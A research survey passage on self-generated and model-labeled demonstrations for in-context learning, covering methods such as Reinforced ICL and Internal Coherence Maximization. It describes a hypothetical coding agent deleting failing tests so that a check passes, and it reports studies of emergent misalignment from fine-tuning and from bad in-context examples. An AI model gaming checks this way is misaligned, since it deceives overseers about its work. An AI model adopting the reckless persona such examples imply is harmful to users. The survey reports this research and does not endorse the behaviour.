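In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured thirteen features of style. All three models changed every feature in the same direction. Contractions and words like "I" became rarer, while words became longer and more varied. The direction was the same whether the prompt used the word "improve" or just "rewrite". A program using style alone could match only 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites to their originals, and it did little better than chance with the other two models.

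The rewrites seemed to preserve the stories' content. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.84 to 0.90, on a scale where unrelated texts scored 0.22, so van Nuenen concluded that the models had mainly changed the form. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of measurement in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* but reached a different conclusion. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and compared models' revisions with the students' own. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and pushed the essays in a common direction, even when told to make only minimal edits.

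The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. A rewrite can be far closer to its original than to a random text and still differ from the original more than a careful human edit would. It can also reverse a key point. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", and a Claude model asked only to fix the grammar wrote that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits.

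An error like that matters more in a demonstration than in a single essay, because the demonstration is in the prompt for every answer. But with only three examples, a builder can easily compare each revision with its original line by line.

The loss of style matters less if the builder wants a uniform assistant voice anyway, but it defeats the purpose of using human examples if they were chosen for their variety or plainness. In van Nuenen's tests, asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by only 32%, mostly by stopping the models from adding flourishes. They still tended to remove contractions and first-person words. Even with that instruction, a model would probably turn the forum user's "not on silk though" into a complete sentence.

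## Models that write their own examples for tasks with known answers

RIDE and DRPO used a stronger model to improve the examples for a weaker one. A model can also write its own examples. Most research on self-generated examples covers classification, maths, code and agent tasks, where a program can check the answers, so researchers can measure whether the examples helped and discard the wrong ones. Both are harder with an open-ended question, such as one about candle wax, so it is unclear how much of this evidence applies to assistants. Findings about correct answers probably apply less well to assistants than findings about which kinds of text a model can easily imitate.

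Most of these experiments also used trained assistants, which can follow an instruction like "write three new examples". A base model might instead continue the list of instructions.

### Early methods

The earliest of these methods, *Self-Generated In-Context Learning* (SG-ICL; Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2022), used a base model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, to write examples for four classification tasks. To classify a film review, GPT-J was first given that review and a request such as 'Generate a "negative" review:'. It wrote eight reviews with labels chosen in advance, and these went into the prompt as demonstrations. On two sets of film reviews, eight self-generated examples worked better than up to five human-labeled ones, so Kim and colleagues valued each at about 0.6 of a human-labeled example (5/8 ≈ 0.6). That figure comes from one model and one kind of text, so it can't be assumed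 to apply to others.

In *SELF-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the model chose the labels too. Given a task description and a test question, an OpenAI model wrote three new questions, answered each separately, and then answered the test question with the three question-answer pairs in its prompt. On 23 hard reasoning tasks, average accuracy rose from 50.8% to 53.9%. When the model reasoned step by step, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.5%. Three real examples also gave 55.5%, but they seem to have contained no reasoning, so the fairer comparison is with the 53.9% the model reached without step-by-step reasoning.

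Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, proposed a similar method called self-contemplation prompting. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 scored 33.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, using this method and 31.2% using hand-written examples. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored 77.0% and 77.4% respectively. Despite the similar scores on GSM8K, only one of the two methods gave the right answer on about 22% of its questions.

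The researchers also checked the examples the model wrote for 20 GSM8K questions it answered correctly and 20 it answered incorrectly. All five examples were correct for 13 of the questions it got right, but for only 2 of those it got wrong. Bad examples may have caused the wrong answers, but the model also tends to write harder examples for harder questions, so difficulty could explain both.

Weaker models are worse at writing their own examples. With earlier versions of GPT-3.5, self-generated examples worked less well than hand-written ones, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the instructions. Chen and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a task description and a question about causes, and its accuracy on that task fell from 42.3% with no examples to 12.3% with examples it wrote itself. Across tasks, this model was more likely to ignore the required format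 and to invent questions that didn't represent the task. A weak model may not be able to work out what a typical question looks like from a description alone.

*From Cross-Task Examples to In-Task Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem that a model's labels can be unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. Its method gives the model labeled examples from a better-known task to help it label a few examples of the new one. A smaller program then uses those labels to label the rest.

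### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

Agarwal, Singh and colleagues introduced *Reinforced ICL* in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). The model writes several chains of reasoning for each question in a training set, and a program keeps those that end in the answer given in the set.

A right answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning, though. Suppose a problem asks how many candles there are in two boxes of two. Adding 2 + 2 and multiplying 2 × 2 both give the right answer, so the filter would keep both chains of reasoning. The one that adds could then mislead the model on other problems, such as three boxes of five, where adding gives 8 instead of 15.

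*From Observation to Intervention* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter filter. A model turns each chain of reasoning into a short program and replaces its numbers with those from similar problems. An example stays in the pool only if its program solves enough of those problems. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which reasoned step by step even without examples.

| Task | No examples | Hand-written | Reinforced ICL | Stricter filter |
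|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 72.0% | 79.0% | 81.9% | 82.1% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 80.1% | 81.3% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| Date understanding | 70.8% | 73.2% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Object counting | 73.2% | 86.0% | 77.6% | 80.0% |
| Word sorting | 52.8% | 54.0% | 50.8% | 59.6% |

Reinforced ICL beat the hand-written examples in maths but lost to them on the other three tasks. On dates, it scored 17 points lower than using no examples. The stricter filter helped on every task in the table, but hand-written examples still did best on dates and object counting. The stricter filter also kept only 52% of examples instead of 86% in maths, and 27% instead of 63% in the logic tasks.

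Any filter of this kind also removes the questions the model never gets right, so the remaining examples lean towards problems it can already solve.

Most questions people ask an assistant have no answer key, so a builder would have to filter examples with a reward model, an LLM judge, or mutually consistent labels generated by the model. In a mixed set, the builder could still apply the strict filter to maths and coding examples by checking them against known answers.

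### Reasoning in the model's own words

Correctness may matter less than whether the examples suit the model. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) had each model write its own reasoning for questions from published datasets, sampling ten attempts per question. They compared this reasoning with the datasets' own. For some models they used only attempts with wrong final answers, and for others they used the first attempt, right or wrong. The table gives average accuracy over five random orders of the examples.

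| Task | Model | Own reasoning used | Examples | With dataset's reasoning | With own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong answers only | 16 | 23.6% | 35.6% |
| Geometry | Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong answers only | 90 | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| Geometry | Qwen2.5-14B | Wrong answers only | 16 | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Geometry | Qwen2.5-14B | Wrong answers only | 90 | 57.4% | 59.5% |
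| Number theory | Qwen3-8B | First attempt | 16 | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Number theory | Qwen3-8B | First attempt | 128 | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | First attempt | 16 | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | First attempt | 128 | 91.2% | 94.4% |

Surprisingly, reasoning with wrong answers made better demonstrations than the dataset's correct solutions. Chung and colleagues argue that a model can more easily follow reasoning it might have written itself. Song and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why Llama-2-chat's answers made better demonstrations than GPT-3.5-turbo's. Another possible explanation is that a model's own solutions share one layout, while a dataset's solutions vary. Testing the dataset's solutions rewritten in a single format would help separate the two explanations.

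If familiarity is the cause, a stronger model's reasoning should also work less well than the model's own. Chung and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-8B the reasoning of a stronger model:

| Examples (number theory) | Stronger model's reasoning | Own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86.3% | 83.6% |
| 32 | 89.6% | 87.4% |
| 64 | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| 128 | 81.2% | 88.5% |

The model's own reasoning was better only in the two larger sets. In geometry, Llama-3.1-8B did better with its own reasoning at three of the four sizes, by at most 2.6 points, and equally well at the other. An assistant's prompt usually has fewer than 32 examples, so these results don't rule out using a stronger model's reasoning.

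Chung and colleagues also report that the advantage of a model's own reasoning shrinks as models improve, which is plausible but not well established. They base this on their main experiment, in which Qwen3-14B gained less than Qwen3-8B. But when they repeated the number theory test with new examples in five different orders, Qwen3-14B gained an average of 3.7 points and Qwen3-8B about 1.8. In geometry, Llama-3.1-8B gained much more than the stronger Qwen2.5-14B, which fits the trend, but these models differ in more than strength.

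Another test suggests that a model learns little from the individual reasoning steps in its examples when it has few of them. The researchers kept every question and answer but replaced all the reasoning with that of the first example. With 16 geometry examples, Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 57.6% and Qwen3-14B's rose from 66.2% to 67.0%. With 128 examples, accuracy fell by 1.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.5 for Qwen3-14B. Zhao and colleagues found that mismatched answers did far more harm, but they used base models, whereas these Qwen models work through each problem before answering.

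Choosing examples by the similarity of their questions failed on reasoning tasks. For a problem about a right triangle with a line drawn from its right angle to the opposite side, the search found a problem about triangles with 60° angles. The questions look alike, but the shortcut that solves the 60° problem doesn't work for the right triangle.

The order of the examples mattered more as the sets grew. Chung and colleagues treated the examples' embeddings e₁, e₂, … as points along a path and looked for an order with few sharp turns, where the turn at example i is the angle between (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) and (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ). With 64 geometry examples, this method raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 75.4% to 80.8%, but with 128 it made almost no difference.

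### Writing an example compared with reading one

In *Not the Example, but the Process* (Gwak, Jung and colleagues, 2026), the benefit of self-generated examples comes from writing them. The researchers compared three kinds of prompt:

- *Zero-shot*: the model answers the test question with no example.
- *Integrated*: the model writes a similar problem with its answer, then answers the test question in the same response.
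- *Decoupled*: the model writes the problem and answer first. A new prompt then presents them as a ready-made example.

One test question was how many ways there are to put five distinguishable balls in three distinguishable boxes (3⁵ = 243). The model wrote a version with four balls and two boxes and gave the answer 16. In the main tests, the models had to give only final answers, and nobody checked the examples they wrote. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

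| Model | Zero-shot | Integrated | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.27% | 39.43% | 37.45% |
| GPT-4o | 33.33% | 37.86% | 32.65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.36% | 38.40% | 36.35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.26% | 28.34% | 26.69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.98% | 12.94% | 9.86% |

Integrated prompts did best throughout. GPT-4o did not benefit from the decoupled example, but the other four models gained 1.4 to 4.2 points. On GSM8K, the decoupled example changed every model's accuracy by less than one point.

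The quality of the examples doesn't explain why GPT-4o does better with integrated prompts than with decoupled ones. When Gwak and colleagues moved the examples from its integrated responses into decoupled prompts, GPT-4o scored only 33.7% on MATH. When it had to copy out a decoupled example before answering, it scored 35.9%, which closed more than half of the gap between the two kinds of prompt even though the model invented nothing.

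A simpler explanation is that writing anything gives the model more computation before it answers. Even writing 50 random letters before the answer raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on GSM8K slightly, from 32.7% to 33.8%. When Gemini could reason step by step on MATH, the integrated prompt's lead over zero-shot shrank from 4.0 points to 0.8.

The content of an example also matters. When Llama-3.3-70B added an explanation of why it had created the problem, its decoupled score on GSM8K rose from 33.6% to 41.6%, above the 35.2% for an integrated example without an explanation. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the examples themselves contribute little.

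### Whether the two studies conflict

Chung and colleagues found that a model's own examples are especially useful, while Gwak and colleagues found that they add little once separated from the writing. The designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Chung and colleagues | Gwak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the questions | Published dataset | The model |
| What each example contains | Full reasoning and an answer | Usually only an answer |
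| Number of examples | 16 to 128 | Usually one |
| Main comparison | Other people's or models' reasoning | No example, or writing one in the same response |

The measurements don't conflict. Chung and colleagues used only "decoupled" examples, which the models had written beforehand, and Gwak and colleagues never compared a model's own examples with anyone else's. A model could do better with its own reasoning than with the dataset's and still do best with no examples. That may be true of some models without a separate reasoning stage, whose accuracy often fell as Chung and colleagues added more of the dataset's examples. The reasoning models' accuracy generally rose with more examples, so reading them did help.

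The broader claim that the process matters rather than the examples does conflict with earlier work. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant or Random*, had GPT-3.5 write worked examples and solve the test problem in the same response. They compared this with a fixed set that the model had written once and people had checked:

| Examples | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant problems, written in the same response | 71.5% | 33.3% |
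| Random maths problems, written in the same response | 75.1% | 36.3% |
| Fixed maths problems, checked by people | 75.7% | 36.8% |
| Fixed biology problems, checked by people | 77.9% | 34.9% |

Both fixed sets did better than relevant examples written in the same response. Llama-3.1-8B also scored 81.0% on GSM8K with the biology set, compared with 74.8% with relevant examples it wrote itself. Unlike most of Gwak and colleagues' examples, the fixed examples contained full solutions, and people had made sure they were correct.

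Qin and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of the examples matters, not their relevance. GPT-3.5 made more mistakes when it tried to write relevant problems. In a sample from MATH, 62% of the relevant examples were correct, compared with 86% of the random maths examples. But one of their tests suggests that relevance helps once the answers are right. When they replaced the answers with GPT-4's, accuracy on MATH rose to 44.4% with the relevant examples and 40.0% with the random ones. On the easier GSM8K, both kinds of example worked about equally well.

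Every example in an assistant's fixed prompt is decoupled. To benefit from writing examples, the model would have to invent a new one before each reply, which would make users wait. More encouragingly, the success of the biology examples suggests that a few clear, complete answers can help with questions on other subjects, as URIAL's three examples do.

### Hundreds of self-labeled examples

Checking examples by hand is practical for a few but not for a thousand. *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (Gu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's confidence instead. In the basic version, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini starts with 16 human-labeled examples and labels a large pool of real inputs, stating its confidence in each label. A program keeps the 10% of examples with the highest stated confidence and draws demonstrations from them.

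Accuracy usually peaked at 500 to 1,000 self-labeled examples in classification and 100 to 200 in translation. Without the filter, the larger prompts scored lower than the 16 human-labeled examples in 20 of 32 tests.

Gu and colleagues think the scores fall after the peak because wrong labels accumulate. To check that long prompts weren't the cause, they used only human labels, and accuracy kept rising past the earlier peaks. They also labeled in batches, using confident labels from earlier batches as examples for the next. On one task this raised accuracy from 73.5% to 78.5%. At least half of each batch had to be varied, because a run of similar examples biased the later labels.

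The winner's curse probably inflates the reported gains. Each gain is for the number of examples that worked best on that task, apparently chosen on the test questions, and most test sets had only 100 to 200 questions. The published version, *Many-Shot Scaling of In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Demonstrations* (2026), no longer calls the pattern a "scaling law" in its title or abstract.

Confidence is also a weaker filter than an answer key. On five reasoning tests, Reinforced ICL tied with the confidence filter once and beat it four times, by up to 12 points.

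An assistant is unlikely to need so many examples, given how early the gains leveled off in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

### Agents that reuse their own successes

An agent, a model that completes tasks by taking actions such as running commands, can build up examples in much the same way as Reinforced ICL. It attempts a set of training tasks, and a program saves the successful runs, using a check on success instead of an answer key. When the agent faces a new task, the program retrieves saved runs from similar tasks and puts them in the prompt.

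That check covers the whole run, so a successful run can still contain useless steps, just as a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. It can also reward the wrong behavior. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and the remaining tests pass, a simple check would count the run as a success, and the saved run would then teach the agent to delete tests.

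## Labels chosen by the model without human supervision

Reinforced ICL needs an answer key, and an agent that reuses its own runs needs a way to test whether they succeeded. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs neither. A base model labels existing pairs of questions and candidate answers, for example by marking a solution to a maths problem "True" or "False", so it selects the examples but doesn't write them.

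The method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), searches for the labels that fit together best according to the base model. Researchers can then put the labeled items in a prompt or fine-tune a model on them.

### How ICM scores a set of labels

The main part of the score is *mutual predictability*. For each item, the model reads all the other items with their labels and computes the probability of this item's label. The score adds up the logarithms:

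P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D without item i), summed over the items i

D is the labeled set, xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its label. P(D) is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can pick up from its context. Unfortunately, "label everything True" is such a rule. The second part of the score, I(D), therefore counts logical contradictions, such as two "True" solutions to one problem with different answers. The full objective is

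U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50.

Suppose two forum users answer the candle wax question, one with "brown paper and a warm iron" and the other with "buy a new tablecloth". Two more answer a question about ink on a shirt, with "dab it with rubbing alcohol" and "wear a jumper over it". ICM has to label four claims:

1. The brown paper answer is more helpful than the new tablecloth answer.
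2. The new tablecloth answer is more helpful than the brown paper answer.
3. The alcohol answer is more helpful than the jumper answer.
4. The jumper answer is more helpful than the alcohol answer.

The table uses invented probabilities, and for simplicity all four labels in a row have the same one. I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, once for each member.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
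|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 90% | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, True, False, True | 60% | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, False, False, True | 30% | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 91% | −0.38 | 4 | −22.9 |

The sensible labels in the first row rank highest. The second row reverses all of them and also contains no contradictions, so it ranks lower only because it conflicts with the model's concept of "more helpful."

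The last row scores only slightly below the best one. With α at 50, contradictions lower U so little that this row would have the highest score, −14.3, if its probabilities were 95%. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U left many contradictions, so they added a separate step to repair them.

### The search

Even 100 items with two possible labels each allow 2¹⁰⁰ labelings, so ICM can't try them all. Instead it builds up the set gradually:

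1. A program gives random labels to a few items, usually eight.
2. It picks another item, or returns to one that already has a label. It favors unlabeled items with a logical connection to labeled ones.
3. The model gives the item its most likely label in view of the others. The program then looks for contradictions and tries consistent alternatives.
4. If U rises, the program keeps the change. If U changes by a negative amount Δ, the program keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T).

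The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept when T is 10 and an 8% chance when T is 2. Early on, the search can therefore move away from a poor labeling that no single change would fix.

The search usually got stuck when it started with random labels on every item. When it started with no labels, the model had too little information to identify the task reliably. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately, because later steps corrected many of those labels.

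### Fine-tuning on the labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned base Llama-3.1 models on ICM's labels and on labels from other sources. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other two tasks. The table gives accuracy on test items.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
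| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (crowdsourced labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

On the first two tasks, the base model's own labels worked almost as well as correct ones. On Alpaca, they beat the human labels by 2.5 points. But each human training label came from one annotator, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four. The result shows only that ICM's labels predicted majority opinion better than labels from single annotators did, not that they beat human judgment in general.

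The TruthfulQA result is probably inflated. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule for this dataset uses the correct labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and its candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The correct label for all four is False, so the rule forces ICM to label them all True or all False. If the model labels one of them correctly, the rule ensures that the other three are correct too.

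### Labels in the prompt

The prompting tests are more relevant to in-context alignment, though the "response" in each example is only a label. Wen and colleagues filled the prompt with as many labeled items as would fit, up to 160 for Alpaca. To check whether the model was insensitive to wrong labels, they also tested sets with the same number of errors placed at random. ICM's labels did substantially better. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, and Chung and colleagues make a similar argument about self-written reasoning.

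In another prompting test, the model picked which of two blog posts a man had written. Its accuracy was about 80% with either ICM's labels or correct ones, compared with 60% for human annotators. However, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% with no examples at all, so the labels added little.

### Training an assistant from Claude

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM labeled which response was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 6,000 pairs. A reward model trained on these labels then labeled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs, and the researchers trained a final reward model on the full set. This final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while one trained on Anthropic's human labels scored 72.2%.

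Each reward model was used to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. In comparisons judged by a third Anthropic reward model, the assistant trained without human labels beat the human-supervised one 60% of the time. Both assistants were far weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer and won 92% of comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

In a later version of the paper, the assistant trained from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, only matched its human-supervised counterpart on average. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. None of these assistants had ICM's examples in its prompt, so their success is evidence about training data, not about demonstrations in a prompt.

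### How much simpler methods recover

Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much of ICM's success depends on its elaborate score. For each simpler method, they measured how much it closed the accuracy gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. If accuracy is 50% without examples and 70% with correct labels, a method that reaches 60% closes half the gap.

Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, the score with a single randomly labeled example was within one point of the score with correctly labeled ones. As Min and colleagues found with classification, much of the benefit seems to come from showing the model what the task looks like.

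The best simple method was *consistent bootstrapping*, in which the model labels some items, a program removes contradictions, and the results serve as examples for labeling the next batch. Two rounds closed 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting tests and 91% to 99% in fine-tuning. Bootstrapping may raise mutual predictability indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones, but it does not compute ICM's score.

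Bootstrapping is also much faster than ICM. ICM recomputes the probability of every label in the set each time it tests a change, so the amount of computation grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Labeling 256 items with Llama-3.1-70B took ICM hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing the original results. With the official code and the same settings, accuracy on Alpaca's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Without correct labels, a builder wouldn't know when to stop the search. They also found a stray space at the end of the original prompts, which made Llama tend to predict a number next and slightly lowered its scores when it was given no examples.

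*Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, a small reimplementation by the GitHub user mychiffonn, omitted the step that repairs contradictions and scored only 56% to 60% on 100 TruthfulQA items. It also used a different model, so the low score is weak evidence that the repairs matter.

Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 items improved fine-tuning on correct labels by around 10 points, but mostly didn't improve the simple unsupervised methods. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size. Their explanation is that the model learns something new from large training sets, which it can't do from its own labels.

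### Consistent labels for the wrong concept

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the supervision in methods like ICM comes from pretraining. Their mathematical analysis predicts that these methods will succeed when the base model's expectations are close to the truth. A coherent set of labels can't correct a consistent error in those expectations.

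ICM also cannot reveal a preference that the model has no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues invented a judge who likes only poems that mention the sun, then asked Llama-3.1-70B which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance. In a forum post about *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, they acknowledge that people still have to describe the task and have limited control over the resulting model.

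It is worse if the labels look fine but track a property other than the intended one. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency conditions of an earlier method. Mutual predictability rules out some of these features, but "more polite" might be as easy to predict as "more helpful".

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested bootstrapping and several other methods for this problem, but not ICM. When the task was to label whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. Adding a note that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points.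 Bootstrapping did resist one distraction. When the task was to label comments for sexual explicitness, it did not mostly label them for toxicity instead.

Most methods also did badly when the task was to spot malicious computer commands and nearly all the training items were safe. Someone choosing safety examples could face the same problem, since harmful responses may be rare in the pool.

Labels based on the wrong concept can even score well. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to everyday moral judgments with four open models. ICM's labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time. On a second test, Llama-3.1-8B reached 86% on common-sense morality but only 60% on comparing how pleasant two outcomes were.

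They also report that ICM cut social bias, measured by how often a model failed to affirm that some group had a human right. The failure rate was 4.1% with ICM and about 12% for the base models. But a model that labeled all 8,094 statements True would have a failure rate of zero, and mutual predictability favors uniform labels. The lower rate could therefore reflect either less bias or more uniform answers.

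### Choosing examples of a group's values

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) comes closest to using ICM for in-context alignment. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B labeled examples of what a particular group thinks or prefers, and the version trained as an assistant received these labeled examples in its prompt.

| Task | ICM's labels | Correct labels |
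|---|---|---|
| Predict survey answers in 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Predict survey answers of US political groups | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Pick the response a type of user prefers | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Write an answer that represents a US political group (score up to 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Only the last task used prompts containing full answers to imitate. Models had written the answers for Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, and ICM picked those that seemed to represent each group. These worked slightly less well than answers chosen using human ratings.

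Mahbub and colleagues conclude that the coherence of the labels matters as well as their accuracy. When they changed ICM's labels at random but kept the same overall accuracy, scores fell by about eight points on both surveys. But ICM's labels are coherent because the base model assigns them high probability, so the test can't separate the effect of coherence from that of familiarity.

ICM needs a fairly capable model. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, using its examples gave worse results than using none on three of the four tasks. ICM also did badly for some countries, probably because the training text contained too little about them. For each of the three worst, Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, Mahbub and colleagues added four human labels on the questions where ICM was least certain and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with 42%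 when the four labels were on random questions. Such a large gain suggests that the search had first settled on labels that were consistent with each other but wrong about Nigerian opinion.

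## When examples change behaviour beyond their own subject

Demonstrations can change a model's answers on subjects that none of them mention. Sometimes this helps, as when Askell and colleagues' prompt made models less harmful even though it contained no examples of refusals. It can also do harm. A model shown a few reckless answers about money may give a lonely user reckless advice about friends. Anyone choosing examples therefore has to check what kind of assistant the examples together imply, as well as whether each answer is sound.

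### Emergent misalignment

Examples of one narrow fault can make a model behave badly in general. Researchers first saw this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, in fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on answers that gave novice programmers insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave some hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a forum post by two of the researchers, this happened in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight chosen questions.

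In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the work, Evans (2025) described a control experiment in which the effect almost vanished when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code and gave a reason. This suggests that the effect occurs because a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to leave flaws undisclosed, so training on such flaws makes the assistant more malicious in general. Flaws that the user asked for reveal little about the assistant.

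In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) generalise this by asking of any training example, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They describe prompts in similar terms.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, express the idea with Bayes' rule:

log [ p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) ] = log [ p(c) / p(c′) ] + log [ p(x | c) / p(x | c′) ]

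Here c is a particular character, c′ is any other behavior, and x is the examples in the prompt. The first term on the right is the weight the model gives c without any examples. The second term grows with each example that is more likely to come from c than from c′.

Suppose the odds that an assistant is reckless start at 1 to 999, and each example is three times as likely to come from a reckless assistant as from a careful one. The probability that the assistant is reckless is then 0.9% after two examples, 7.5% after four, 42% after six and 87% after eight. It rises slowly at first and then sharply. Bigelow and colleagues found curves of this shape when they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples, though each further example had less effect than the one before.

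One careless answer about candle wax could just be a mistake. Eight careless answers on different subjects point to a careless assistant.

### Bad examples in a prompt

Betley and colleagues were unable to reproduce emergent misalignment in context, but according to the forum post, they hadn't run very extensive experiments. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found it in models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families. With 16 bad examples on one narrow subject in the prompt, between 1% and 24% of answers to harmless, unrelated questions were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Two examples were sometimes enough. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and explicit reasoning didn't reliably protect them.

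Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between being safe and following the context. In support of this, telling a model to put safety first reduced misalignment, and telling it to put the context first increased misalignment. The result doesn't rule out the explanation based on character, because an instruction to be safe is also evidence about what kind of assistant the prompt describes.

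### The same answers in different frames

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether bad text in the prompt is enough on its own to change a model's behaviour on other subjects. The study presented sets of eight bad answers about personal finance or extreme sports in two ways. In the demonstration format, the answers followed users' questions, and the prompt ended with a space for the next response. In the document format, the same answers appeared without the questions, as excerpts to consult.

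Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 other questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. With the financial answers, 30.6% of responses were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. With the sports answers, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%.

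The gap appeared in all ten sets for each subject. It also held on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime, where 28.6% of answers were still misaligned with the financial demonstrations. Human raters who didn't know which frame each answer came from found similar gaps.

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues tried further frames with one set of financial answers:

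| How the bad answers appeared | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as case reports | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

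Attributing the bad answers to an assistant had little effect by itself. The effects were large when an instruction or the layout of the demonstrations prompted the model to continue the pattern. With the instruction, 54.3% of responses were misaligned when the text was harmful, and none were when it was replaced with safe text of the same length.

In-context alignment works only if the model continues the pattern in its example conversations. The builder can't remove the model's tendency to do this, so they have to control what the examples contain.

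The apparently reassuring result for negative examples comes from one strong model. The weaker assistants that Cho and colleagues tested did copy examples labelled as failures.

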